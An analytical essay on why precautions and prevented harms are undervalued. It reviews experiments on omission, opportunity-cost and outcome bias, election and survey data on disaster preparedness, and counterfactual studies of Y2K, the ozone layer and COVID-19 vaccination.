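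The 33.3% save rate is uncertain because it comes from only 18 kicks (6.3% of 286), of which keepers saved six. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 16% and 56%. And as The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out, shooters would soon start aiming for the sides if keepers stayed put more often. Keepers probably do jump too much, but they are unlikely to save a third of all penalties by standing still.

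Bar-Eli and his co-authors explain why goalkeepers jump with norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people react more strongly to an outcome when its cause was unusual, because they can easily imagine the usual thing happening instead. In most situations the usual thing is to do nothing, so people feel worse about a bad result if they acted. Goalkeepers usually jump, so they should feel worse about a goal if they stood still. When the researchers asked goalkeepers, 15 said that their position would affect how bad they felt about letting in a goal, and 11 of those said they would feel worse if they had stayed in the centre. These answers fit the theory, but the sample is tiny.

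In 1994, Baron and Ritov tested norm theory's more general prediction, that acting strengthens both good and bad feelings about an outcome, with 62 students at Ben-Gurion University. The students considered two investors who each earned 6,000 shekels, one by keeping his old shares and the other by switching. When each would have earned 4,000 more by choosing differently, about 68% of the students thought the one who kept his shares would feel better. When 6,000 was the better of the two possible results, 58% thought the one who switched would feel better, though this majority was small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was nearly the same when the investors lost money. Overall, the results seem to support the prediction.

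Norm theory does not explain every result. In the replication of the tennis and witness stories, readers expected the person who had kept silent to feel more regret, the reverse of the prediction. Jamison and colleagues suggest that readers may have pictured John regretting that he had not done more to win. Prentice and Koehler proposed in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2003) that what looks like omission bias is sometimes a preference for whatever is normal. Baron and Ritov found such a preference the following year, but it was too small to account for the omission bias in their data.

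Still, the theory suggests why officials might sometimes restrict technology too much and sometimes too little. Like omission bias, it gives them a reason to avoid both approving a new drug and withdrawing an old one. After a disaster, however, governments usually respond, so an official who decides that no new rule is needed would stand out. These predictions are based on students' feelings about shares, and no experiment described here tests them on regulators.

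### Costs that nobody mentions

People who show omission bias know about the harms of both acting and not acting but weigh them differently, whereas people who neglect an opportunity cost never think of it, as the onlookers in Bastiat's parable never think of the shoemaker.

Shane Frederick and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2009. They asked people whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. Some chose simply between buying and not buying, while others were also reminded that not buying would leave them the money for other purchases. The reminder contained no new information, yet it cut the share who would buy from 75% to 55%.

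Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, extended the test to public spending. They asked 957 participants, drawn from the Swedish public and from international experts on setting priorities in health care, to act as policy makers and decide whether to fund a health programme. Those reminded that the money could pay for other health programmes were between six and ten percentage points less likely to fund it, even though policy makers are supposed to know that budgets are limited. The researchers could not confirm the effect for private purchases, where earlier work had found it. Younger participants bought less after the reminder, and older ones bought more.

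Later estimates of the effect are much smaller than the original ones. Across 39 experiments with 12,093 participants, reminders multiplied the odds of choosing the alternative by about 1.48, enough to shift an even split to about 60–40. Without the experiments by Frederick and colleagues, which are outliers, the figure falls to 1.34, or about 57–43, and the signs of publication bias disappear. More than half of the experiments concern consumer goods, and nearly all the choices were hypothetical. Results on public policy range from no effect in a study of health-care rationing to a large effect in a study of criminal punishment.

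So people do overlook alternatives, though not as badly as the DVD experiment suggested. The implications for technology are less clear, because this neglect favours whatever is being proposed. People may overlook the benefits that a safety rule would block, or the hospitals or flood walls that the money for a new technology's subsidy could have built. The public may ignore the hidden costs of regulation, but the experiments give just as much support to the claim that it ignores the hidden costs of innovation. It is also easier to remind people of other uses for money than of a medicine that no company developed, because someone would first have to guess what the medicine would have been.

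People can also misjudge the cost of a precaution even when they have been told it. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) describes an experiment with real payments in which the cost of preventing a disaster was unrelated to the damage it would do. Participants believed that costlier disasters would cost more to prevent, even after the researchers had explicitly told them otherwise, a mistake the paper calls cost conflation. They failed to prevent smaller disasters and overpaid to prevent large ones that had cheap solutions. Emphasizing the damage could also backfire, because people came to see the disaster as too big to solve. Campaigners who describe a catastrophe in increasingly frightening terms may therefore persuade some of their audience that nothing affordable would help.

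### Judging by results

Outcome bias is easy to produce in an experiment. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead with the operation. Twenty students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once in a version where the man survived and once, several cases apart, in a version where he died. The average rating was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died.

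The students had all the information that the physician had, so the outcome should have made no difference. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the failures lower.

People are better at keeping an outcome from affecting their judgment when they can compare versions of a story with different outcomes. Spranca and colleagues showed students successful and unsuccessful versions of the same misdeed side by side, and only 9 of 57 rated the successful one as worse in at least one story. Jamison and colleagues showed each person one version and found a moderate effect in the witness story and little or none in the tennis story. People judging a real official see only one version.

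A further experiment by Baron and Hershey is unusual because participants learned what would have happened if a cautious decision-maker had taken the risk. Forty students rated a young man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300 on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if they learned that it would have succeeded, so they did hold the forgone gain against him. Across all the gambles in the experiment, though, the missed outcome changed the ratings by about 5 points, compared with about 10 for the actual outcome.

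The students also rated the cautious man higher than the bold one when both had evidence against their choice or in favour of it. They even rated him higher after his caution had cost him $100 than they rated the gambler who had won. This need not be a mistake, because it is reasonable to prefer a certain $200 to a gamble worth $240 on average. But it suggests that observers may judge caution leniently even when they know what it gave up. In medicine, as Baron and Hershey note, people usually don't know the forgone outcome, so an agency that refuses a good drug would escape even the smaller penalty that the students imposed on the cautious man.

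People can learn the wrong lesson from a near miss, even when they know how close it came to failure. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley described a manager who, under time pressure, skips important checks before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission goes smoothly. In another a flaw causes trouble, but the mission survives because the craft happens to be at a lucky angle to the sun. In a third the angle is unlucky and the craft is lost. Participants, who included NASA staff, rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the loss.

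In a later study of hurricanes with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who learned that earlier storms had spared a house tended to take fewer precautions. But if the description made clear how easily the storm could have done damage, they took more. Their response depended on whether they saw the escape as proof that the house was safe or as a disaster that almost happened.

None of these experiments tests the preparedness paradox directly, because a lucky escape is not quite the same as a successful precaution. In a direct test, researchers would tell participants that a government had prepared for a threat and that nothing had happened. They could give participants the odds from the earlier Bayes' rule example, ask how likely it was that the threat had been real, and check whether the answers were closer to 47%, which allows for the precaution, or to 9%, which ignores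 it. The experiment would be cheap, and it could also show whether a reminder about the precaution helps. Without such results, the claim that people misread successful precautions in this way depends largely on analogy with outcome bias and near misses, and on disputed historical examples.

### What students cannot show about officials

In most of these vignettes, the reader knows both risks and often knows what would have happened otherwise, whereas a real regulator has only an uncertain estimate of each. The vignettes can therefore show how heavily people weigh a forgone benefit described to them. Except in the experiments with reminders, they can't show whether people would have thought of that benefit unaided.

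The reader also has nothing at stake. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, argue that researchers should separate how people choose from how they judge other people's choices, because the two may have different causes. There is fairly good evidence that observers blame acts more than omissions, but mixed evidence that people avoid acting when they make the decision themselves. The distinction matters for regulators because an official with no omission bias who expected to be judged by the observers in these experiments would still have a reason to refuse approval too often.

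Judgments may also depend on whether anyone learns the outcome. In later vaccination scenarios, people accepted less risk from a vaccine when the person deciding would learn how the decision had turned out. Parents who vaccinate will usually notice a serious reaction soon afterwards, but those who refuse may never see the disease. Drug regulators are in the same position, with many more patients and with reporters watching. Vignettes may understate the pressure on these decision-makers because anonymous students rating a story don't feel it.

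The experiments could also overstate the effect. Regulators make the same kind of decision repeatedly, with statisticians, written rules and colleagues who argue with them, and people who choose such work may show the effect more or less strongly than students do. Yeung and colleagues found some indication that the effect varies with a person's responsibility for the outcome, but they had too few studies to be sure. The students who imagined themselves as public health officials had no experience in that role. Persson and Tinghög were an exception in recruiting experts, but those experts were still deciding about an imaginary programme.

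Governments have faced a real choice much like the one in the vaccine story. By 1972 analysts were considering whether to seed hurricanes, which means scattering material into the clouds to weaken the storm. Baron and Ritov recall the argument that governments should not do this even if it reduced the total harm, because a seeded hurricane would hurt different people and the officials would be responsible for them. People made the same objection to a vaccine that would kill a different child, and both objections might come from the same bias. But officials who seed a hurricane, unlike the students in the experiments, also have to expect lawsuits from the owners of the houses it destroys.

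## Voters, officials and spending on prevention: election data and surveys

Natural disasters offer a more realistic test of whether people undervalue prevented harms than asking students to rate stories about vaccines, because a politician who spends public money on flood defences may lose an election. Disasters happen often, the government publishes what it spends before and after them, and presidents can't control where hurricanes strike.

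### Five presidential elections

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared more than 3,000 American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For the three years before each election, they added up federal relief spending, such as payments for lost crops, and federal preparedness spending, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then estimated whether the president's party did better where spending rose, after allowing for disaster damage, the party's previous result, lasting differences between counties and nationwide swings.

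When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Federal budgets also favored relief over preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, disasters caused about $16.5 billion in damage a year, and the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 5 cents, or 1 cent without grants to firefighters, which were mostly for terrorism preparedness. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that critics of the agency's response to earlier disasters had focused on failures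 to help victims afterwards.

Politics also affects who gets relief, which complicates the estimate of relief's effect on votes. Counties that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote received about 1.8% more relief. In *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, Farkas and Kim (2025) found that FEMA staff's decisions after floods also varied with a county's political alignment with the president. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past votes, so this probably doesn't explain their result.

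Voters may ignore preparedness because they cannot see what would have happened without it. Healy and Malhotra could not test this directly, but they tested several other explanations. Projects that a president began and finished within one term earned no votes either, so voters were not just crediting the wrong administration. Larger projects earned no more votes than small ones. Relief from the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief from all three years, so voters did not seem especially forgetful.

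Direct relief payments to individuals won votes, while relief that went to whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, won none. Voters can see a cleared street, so the difficulty of imagining a flood that never happened cannot fully explain why they don't reward preparedness spending, and they may simply reward direct payments. It was impossible to test whether preparedness money paid to individuals would also win votes, because only 0.4% of it went to individuals.

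The contrast between relief and preparedness spending is also less certain in dollars than in percentages. Healy and Malhotra measured proportional changes, and preparedness budgets were so small that an extra dollar per person was a large proportional increase. At the spending levels before the 2000 election, their estimates imply that another dollar of relief per person would have gained the president's party about 0.013 percentage points. Another dollar of preparedness would have lost it about 0.04 points, but the 95% range runs from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.02. The estimates provide no evidence that voters reward preparedness, but they are consistent with a reward as large, per dollar, as the one for relief.

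Election results can show what a politician gained from a type of spending, but not whether voters disliked preparedness, didn't care about it or had never heard of it.

### Where the 15 dollars comes from

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevented, reasoning that a county that has prepared should later suffer less damage than its own history would predict. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the current one. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the extra 1% would have prevented about $49.4 million of it. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1% would have cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar would therefore have prevented $7.37 of damage in one cycle.

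Preparedness also keeps working after that. Healy and Malhotra assumed that it wears out at 6% a year and that the money could have earned 4% elsewhere, which over four years compound to about 26% and 17%. The total value of a dollar is then

7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1)

or about $15.

This is a rare but imprecise measurement of prevented harm. The standard error of the 0.105 figure alone gives a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The $15 estimate is also an average over past projects, and governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less. The damage figures, however, cover only property and crops, so they leave out any lives saved. With these caveats, Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending one more dollar per American, about $291 million in all, would have been worth some $4 billion after costs.

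Other estimates of the saving per dollar spent on prevention vary widely. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the saving at $13 in 2024 and, in research with the insurer Allstate, at up to $33 in 2025, according to Nibbelin's *Resilience Investment Payoffs Outpace Future Costs More Than 30 Times*. Lynch (2026), in *Economic Evidence for Proactive Management of Extreme Weather Disaster Risks*, reviewed 32 studies of whether such measures pay off. Fifteen were favourable, 15 were mixed or conditional, one was unfavourable and one was unclear. The results often depended on the site, the time horizon and how the researchers valued future costs and benefits, so no single ratio applies to all prevention.

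### Asking people directly

Surveys reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) contradict the view that voters are only interested in relief. In 2021, the researchers told 2,932 American adults that prevention means spending ahead to prevent a future disaster, that relief means spending later to respond to one, and that more spending might require higher taxes. Asked which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% relief. Prevention had a clear majority even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. The preference held in a second survey in 2023, although support for spending more had fallen, and by more for prevention than for relief.

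The questions alone did not prompt these answers. Before the survey mentioned prevention, respondents wrote down whatever came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention, nearly as many as the 33% who brought up relief. Prevention also kept its lead after people read arguments for both sides.

Gilens and colleagues asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had or had not increased spending on prevention, and asked the same about relief. Any increase came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

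The survey conditions were very different from those behind the county data, which these results appear to contradict directly. Respondents had just read what the governor had done, which most voters never do. The main questions also named no particular disaster, so respondents weren't picturing flooded families when they thought about relief.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino concluded that the public preferred to put less than half into preparedness, while Gilens and colleagues took the same figure as evidence of support for preparedness. Gilens and colleagues have the better case, since by Bechtel and Mannino's count the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between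 1985 and 2010, which would put preparedness at about 3% of the total. But 48% is also close to the even split that someone with no opinion might choose, so it is weak evidence of a considered view.

Bechtel and Mannino also tested whether people undervalue preparedness because they don't know how well it works. Some respondents first read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more than respondents who had not read this, who gave $44.4 million on average. This increase was modest given the size of the claimed savings, and it was similar among Republicans and Democrats.

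Bechtel and Mannino also asked about a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. They randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support was about 63 on a scale from 10 to 100 when the dam cost $14 million, and less than 5 points higher when it cost $2 million. People seemed to support the dam without paying much attention to its price. Respondents were not offered another use for the money, so opportunity cost neglect may also have inflated support. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to either answer, but more patient people were more willing to invest.

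Surveys can show that people would welcome prevention once someone has described it to them, but give little indication of how much people would pay for it or whether they would think of it when voting. For example, in Lynch's review, all 23 studies that asked people what they wanted or would pay for found demand, but fewer than half of the economic studies were clearly favourable.

### Votes on particular projects

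Ballot measures solve part of this problem because voters decide whether to spend real money on a named project. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state measures devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures had referred 11 of them to voters in general elections, and voters approved nine of those (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums. With only 11 measures, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that prevention is more popular than other measures. The results are still evidence against the idea that voters reject prevention.

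Politicians choose when to ask voters to fund prevention. In 2006, the year after Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. Experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" before the hurricane. In November 2025, four months after floods had killed at least 135 people in the state, Texans approved $1 billion a year for 20 years for flood control and water supply, as Lee (2025) reported in *Texas voters agree to spend more money on flood control*. These results show that voters will pay for prevention soon after a disaster, but they are poor evidence of how people would vote in an ordinary year. The Texas vote also covered water supplies, which people would want anyway.

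### How both findings could be right

People may value prevention but rarely learn that a politician has provided it, which would reconcile the surveys with the county data. Reporters cover rescues and aid deliveries, but few cover a strengthened levee. Healy and Malhotra did not measure media coverage, but one programme from their period provides weak evidence for this explanation. In the late 1990s Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to them in the participating counties than elsewhere. The communities were not a random sample, so other differences may explain this.

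Voters might also know about preparations but doubt that they work. Hartmann (2023) tested this in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, a study in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. In face-to-face interviews, participants compared pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament over six rounds. Every candidate had faced a flood, but they differed in whether they had prepared for it, whether they had provided relief and whether these efforts had worked. Participants gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts. But they valued preparedness that had worked about as much as relief that had worked, and some evidence suggested that they gave more credit for preparing after repeatedly seeing it succeed.

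If Hartmann is right, publicizing spending on prevention would not be enough, because voters would also need to see evidence of what the spending achieved. Distrust of politicians, the mechanism in Gailmard and Patty's model, seems less important here. Hartmann found no evidence that fear of corruption caused voters' doubt, and the Americans whom Gilens and colleagues surveyed did not think corruption was an especially good reason to prefer relief over prevention.

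Neither explanation accounts for why voters did not reward debris removal. That result suggests that some voters respond to personal payments however much they approve of prevention in general. To separate these possibilities, researchers could mail some households a description of flood work completed in their area, mail others the same description with an estimate of the damage it had prevented, and then compare votes by precinct. None of the studies described here does this.

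### Evidence from other countries

Research in Germany and Brazil also finds that relief wins votes. After the Elbe flooded in 2002, the German government's response raised its vote share in affected areas by about 7 percentage points, and a quarter of that gain carried over to the next election, according to a study by Bechtel and Hainmueller quoted in Washington Monthly's *The Lasting Electoral Effects of Natural Disaster Responses* (2011). Hartmann describes a 2018 study by Cavalcanti in which Brazilian voters rewarded the president's party for both drought relief and preparedness, though relief had a larger and more reliable effect. In this case real voters did credit preparation, but they did so after a drought had come.

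Disasters do not reliably make people vote for prevention. JOP Blog's *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, which used a survey of more than 600,000 people and municipal election results, reports that Germany's 2021 floods had a negligible effect on climate concern and on the likelihood of voting Green. But *Flooding the vote* (2025), which followed individual voters through the same floods, found that Green voting rose by four to five points among people who had not voted Green before and fell among those who had. Municipal averages can hide such opposite shifts. A Green vote is also a weak measure of support for flood defences, because someone who wants better defences might vote for any party. In Switzerland, exposure to floods raised support for environmental protection in referendums by about 20%, according to Poliscidata's *Natural Disasters Boost Voter Support For Climate Protection*.

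### What officials think voters want

Politicians act on their own impression of public opinion, which may be wrong. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both legislators and the public were open to spending more on preparedness. Information about past disaster losses increased support even without a forecast of future losses. But legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief, and they believed their constituents cared more about relief.

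Short, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, takes this as a reason for officials to be bolder. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he tells officials who expect no reward, or even punishment, for such spending: "you are wrong." The evidence does not show that. Legislators may misjudge what voters want and still be right about what voters reward, because the county data come from real elections, while the governors were imaginary.

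Officials may respond to news coverage even where voters do not. In a 2022 experiment by Mullin and Hansen, described by Gilens and colleagues, researchers told some local elected officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase. However, the coverage was about a flood that had happened, rather than one that had been prevented.

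## Reconstructing disasters that did not happen: Y2K, the ozone layer and epidemics

Healy and Malhotra could estimate prevented flood damage because thousands of counties had prepared to different degrees and floods recurred. Most famous precautions can't be studied this way. The year 2000 came only once, the planet has one ozone layer, and a pandemic reaches nearly every country within months. In such cases, researchers have to reconstruct the disaster that did not happen. They have compared people who took the precaution with people who did not, calculated the outcome from a known physical or biological mechanism, or extended the trend from the threat's early days.

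### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s wrote years with two digits to save expensive storage, and the practice continued after storage became cheap. A program that read 00 as 1900 would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as minus 65 and treat a credit card valid until 2000 as expired. By the late 1990s, governments and companies were checking for such errors in systems from payroll software to lifts. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts US spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, and the committee took the higher figure from a Newsweek journalist.

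The case that the Y2K work was needed starts with the faults people found in time. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who ran Deloitte's international Y2K business, describes about a dozen in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He has a stake in the answer, but his examples are specific. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier missiles would not have responded to attacking aircraft. A Swedish utility set a reactor's clocks forward to January 1, 2000, as a test, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at an assembly plant, the security system let nobody in or out.

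Finding such faults took a lot of work. Kraft tested 832 of the small industrial computers that run its production lines. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three machines, had a fault. Kraft had to check all the computers to find those three, and it could not ignore the faults because it has to destroy food that comes off an unmonitored line.

A computer fault does not necessarily cause a disaster. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005), who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, points out that engineers have always expected computers to fail. They design critical systems to fall into a safe state, as the gates at a level crossing drop when the power goes. By this reasoning, the Swedish reactor did what it should. Quiggin thinks most organizations should have chosen "fix on failure", which means repairing things only after they break.

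Two aluminium plants show the appeal and limits of fixing on failure. At the end of 1996, a leap year, a date error shut down one plant's control systems and damaged its equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the failure, switched to manual control and avoided the damage. The policy worked for the second plant because the first plant's failure had given it warning.

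Some errors did get through in 2000, most of them trivial. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware. The Pentagon lost its ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of its own attempted repair. One of the most serious failures was also one of the hardest to detect. A program in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some were wrongly told they didn't need further tests. The error surfaced only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

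Counts of these failures can be too low or too high. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had described incidents there. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee's list describes faults at American, Spanish and Japanese nuclear plants, most of them in non-safety or non-critical systems, but no reactor shutdowns in those countries. The committee is unlikely to have missed that many shutdowns.

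### Countries that prepared little

Many people expected unprepared countries to suffer, which would have made the case for the spending easy to make. In March 1999 Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, warned of a "high probability of economic impact" in parts of Latin America, Africa and Asia, in a Washington Post article reposted by the Co-Intelligence Institute. Paraguay's coordinator expected so much disruption that the government would have to declare martial law, according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a news article from January 2000. A British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks.

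Italy's official Y2K body first met only in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy had some trouble in its courts, one of which erased its 1999 data, but otherwise carried on, as did the many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries that had done nothing. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come in 1999, as organizations began their 2000 financial years, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin argues that since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, the best forecast for 2000 was also zero such failures.

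The strongest sceptical evidence about Y2K dates from before the rollover, so nobody could have fitted it to the outcome. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, published the results of his university's audit in *The Millennium Bug* on December 11, 1999. The university has more than a hundred departments and colleges, which between them treat patients, run particle accelerators and rent out rooms. Most of the faulty machines only needed someone to reset the date, and manufacturers had already supplied patches for expensive equipment such as scanners. A few systems, such as door locks and burglar alarms, had to be replaced, but none would have caused a catastrophe if ignored until January. When an electronic lock fails, a locksmith can fit a metal one in half an hour. Some departments also exaggerated their needs, and one asked for a new microwave oven.

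But the manufacturers had written those patches because of the general alarm or, as Anderson says, because customers would otherwise have sued them. His audit measures what the university's own checking added after the suppliers had done theirs. The comparison with Italy has the same weakness. Late starters used software tools that others had paid to develop. Thomas says these tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. Motorola paid for support that kept Italian paging and radio networks running over the New Year, and it helped its Asian suppliers find their faults.

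Italy did prepare for Y2K. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body under the United Nations, divided each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough proxy for how computerized it was. The United States spent about $195 a line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. These figures understate the gap between the United States and Italy because the Americans had started years earlier. Dividing the full $100 billion of American spending by the same 172 million lines gives about $580 a line. If Italy did nearly all its work in 1999, it spent about a sixth as much per line as the United States and fared about as well.

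Quiggin asks why, if Italy could rely on other countries' Y2K fixes, Australia didn't do the same. That is a good question about Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, but it doesn't apply to the world as a whole, because somebody had to write the patches. Comparing countries can show what a country's extra spending achieved while others were fixing the software, but not what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything.

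Repairing large commercial systems, such as those for billing, payroll and card payments, was probably worth doing, because those systems depend on dates and had most of the confirmed faults. Checking ordinary devices and small firms was probably mostly a waste. According to the Senate committee, tests late in 1999 showed a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment. The rate projected a year earlier was 2–3%, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times as high.

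In *Y2K aftermath* (2000), Robin Guenier, who had led Taskforce 2000, compared the spending to fire insurance. That is a fair defence of a precaution against a danger that never came, provided the cost was reasonable. In July 1998 Anderson had guessed at a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain. If the same guess held for the United States and the spending removed the whole risk, $100 billion was a fair price for avoiding a loss of $2 trillion, about a fifth of a year's national output. Counting any smaller failures it prevented would make the spending easier to justify, and some of the money bought new computers that firms would soon have wanted anyway.

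Nobody made this calculation officially. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), a House subcommittee decided that the federal money had been well spent, citing heavy corporate spending as evidence. That is weak evidence if executives had their own reasons to overspend, and Quiggin gives one. A manager who recommended waiting stood to gain little if it worked and could expect blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while a firm would not be sued for fixing too much. Politicians in Fishman and Klunover's model face the same incentives when voters can never discover that a precaution was unnecessary.

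### The ozone layer

Decisions about Y2K rested on anecdotes and on reports from consultants who stood to profit, as Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) complains. The evidence about the ozone layer was of another kind. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, are so stable that they survive until they drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, and two reactions follow:

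Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of each cycle of reactions unchanged. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica that was far worse than models had predicted, because the modellers had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Aircraft flew into the hole in 1987 and found high levels of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone, where ozone was low. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, the same year.

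Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol. They let production of ozone-destroying chemicals grow by 3% a year in a model that linked the atmosphere's chemistry to its temperature and winds. In the simulation, global ozone was 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Polar losses, which are now seasonal, lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then collapsed within five years because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, sunburn-causing ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

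This counterfactual is strong because its most important parts can be checked. Chemists can measure the reaction rates in a laboratory, and modellers can run their models with the real history of emissions and compare the results with satellite records. The treaty was a further test because, according to the theory, ozone would stop declining once chlorine stopped rising, and it has.

The 3% growth rate is the weak point, because it doubles production about every 23 years and much of the damage in 2065 comes from decades of compounding. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, so even without a treaty, governments might well have acted, though late, once the hole was growing. Political responses were harder to predict than the chemistry. Richard Stolarski, one of the paper's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Protocol to work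 as well as it did.

Later simulations have partly addressed this problem by looking at past years. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield and colleagues, 2015) used observed weather and found that, without the protocol, the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep ozone hole, and the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013. These estimates need only a couple of decades of assumed growth in emissions. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young and colleagues, 2021) estimated that, without the protocol, ultraviolet damage to plants would have left enough extra carbon dioxide in the air to add 0.5–1.0°C of warming by the end of the century. That may be right, but it also depends on how plants everywhere would respond to radiation they have never experienced, which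 nobody can check against the satellite record.

### Deaths that vaccines prevented

Epidemics are harder to simulate than chlorine chemistry because people change their behaviour when frightened. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues estimated in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (2025) that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, over a period almost four times as long.

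The gap is wider than those totals suggest. About 57% of the lives in the lower estimate were saved during the Omicron period, and that variant was just emerging when the year Watson's estimate covers ended. Without those lives, the lower estimate is roughly 1.1 million, compared with Watson's 19.8 million.

Watson's group fitted a transmission model to each country's deaths and then ran it again without vaccines. The second run assumed that people and governments would behave as they really had, even with far more people dying around them. Ioannidis's group estimated how many people of each age had caught the virus, how likely they would have been to die without a vaccine, and how much of that risk the vaccine removed. This method does not simulate a different epidemic, so it largely leaves out the infections that vaccination prevented. That omission accounts for less than a quarter of the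 difference between the two estimates, because Watson's group attributed only 4.3 million of the averted deaths to reduced transmission.

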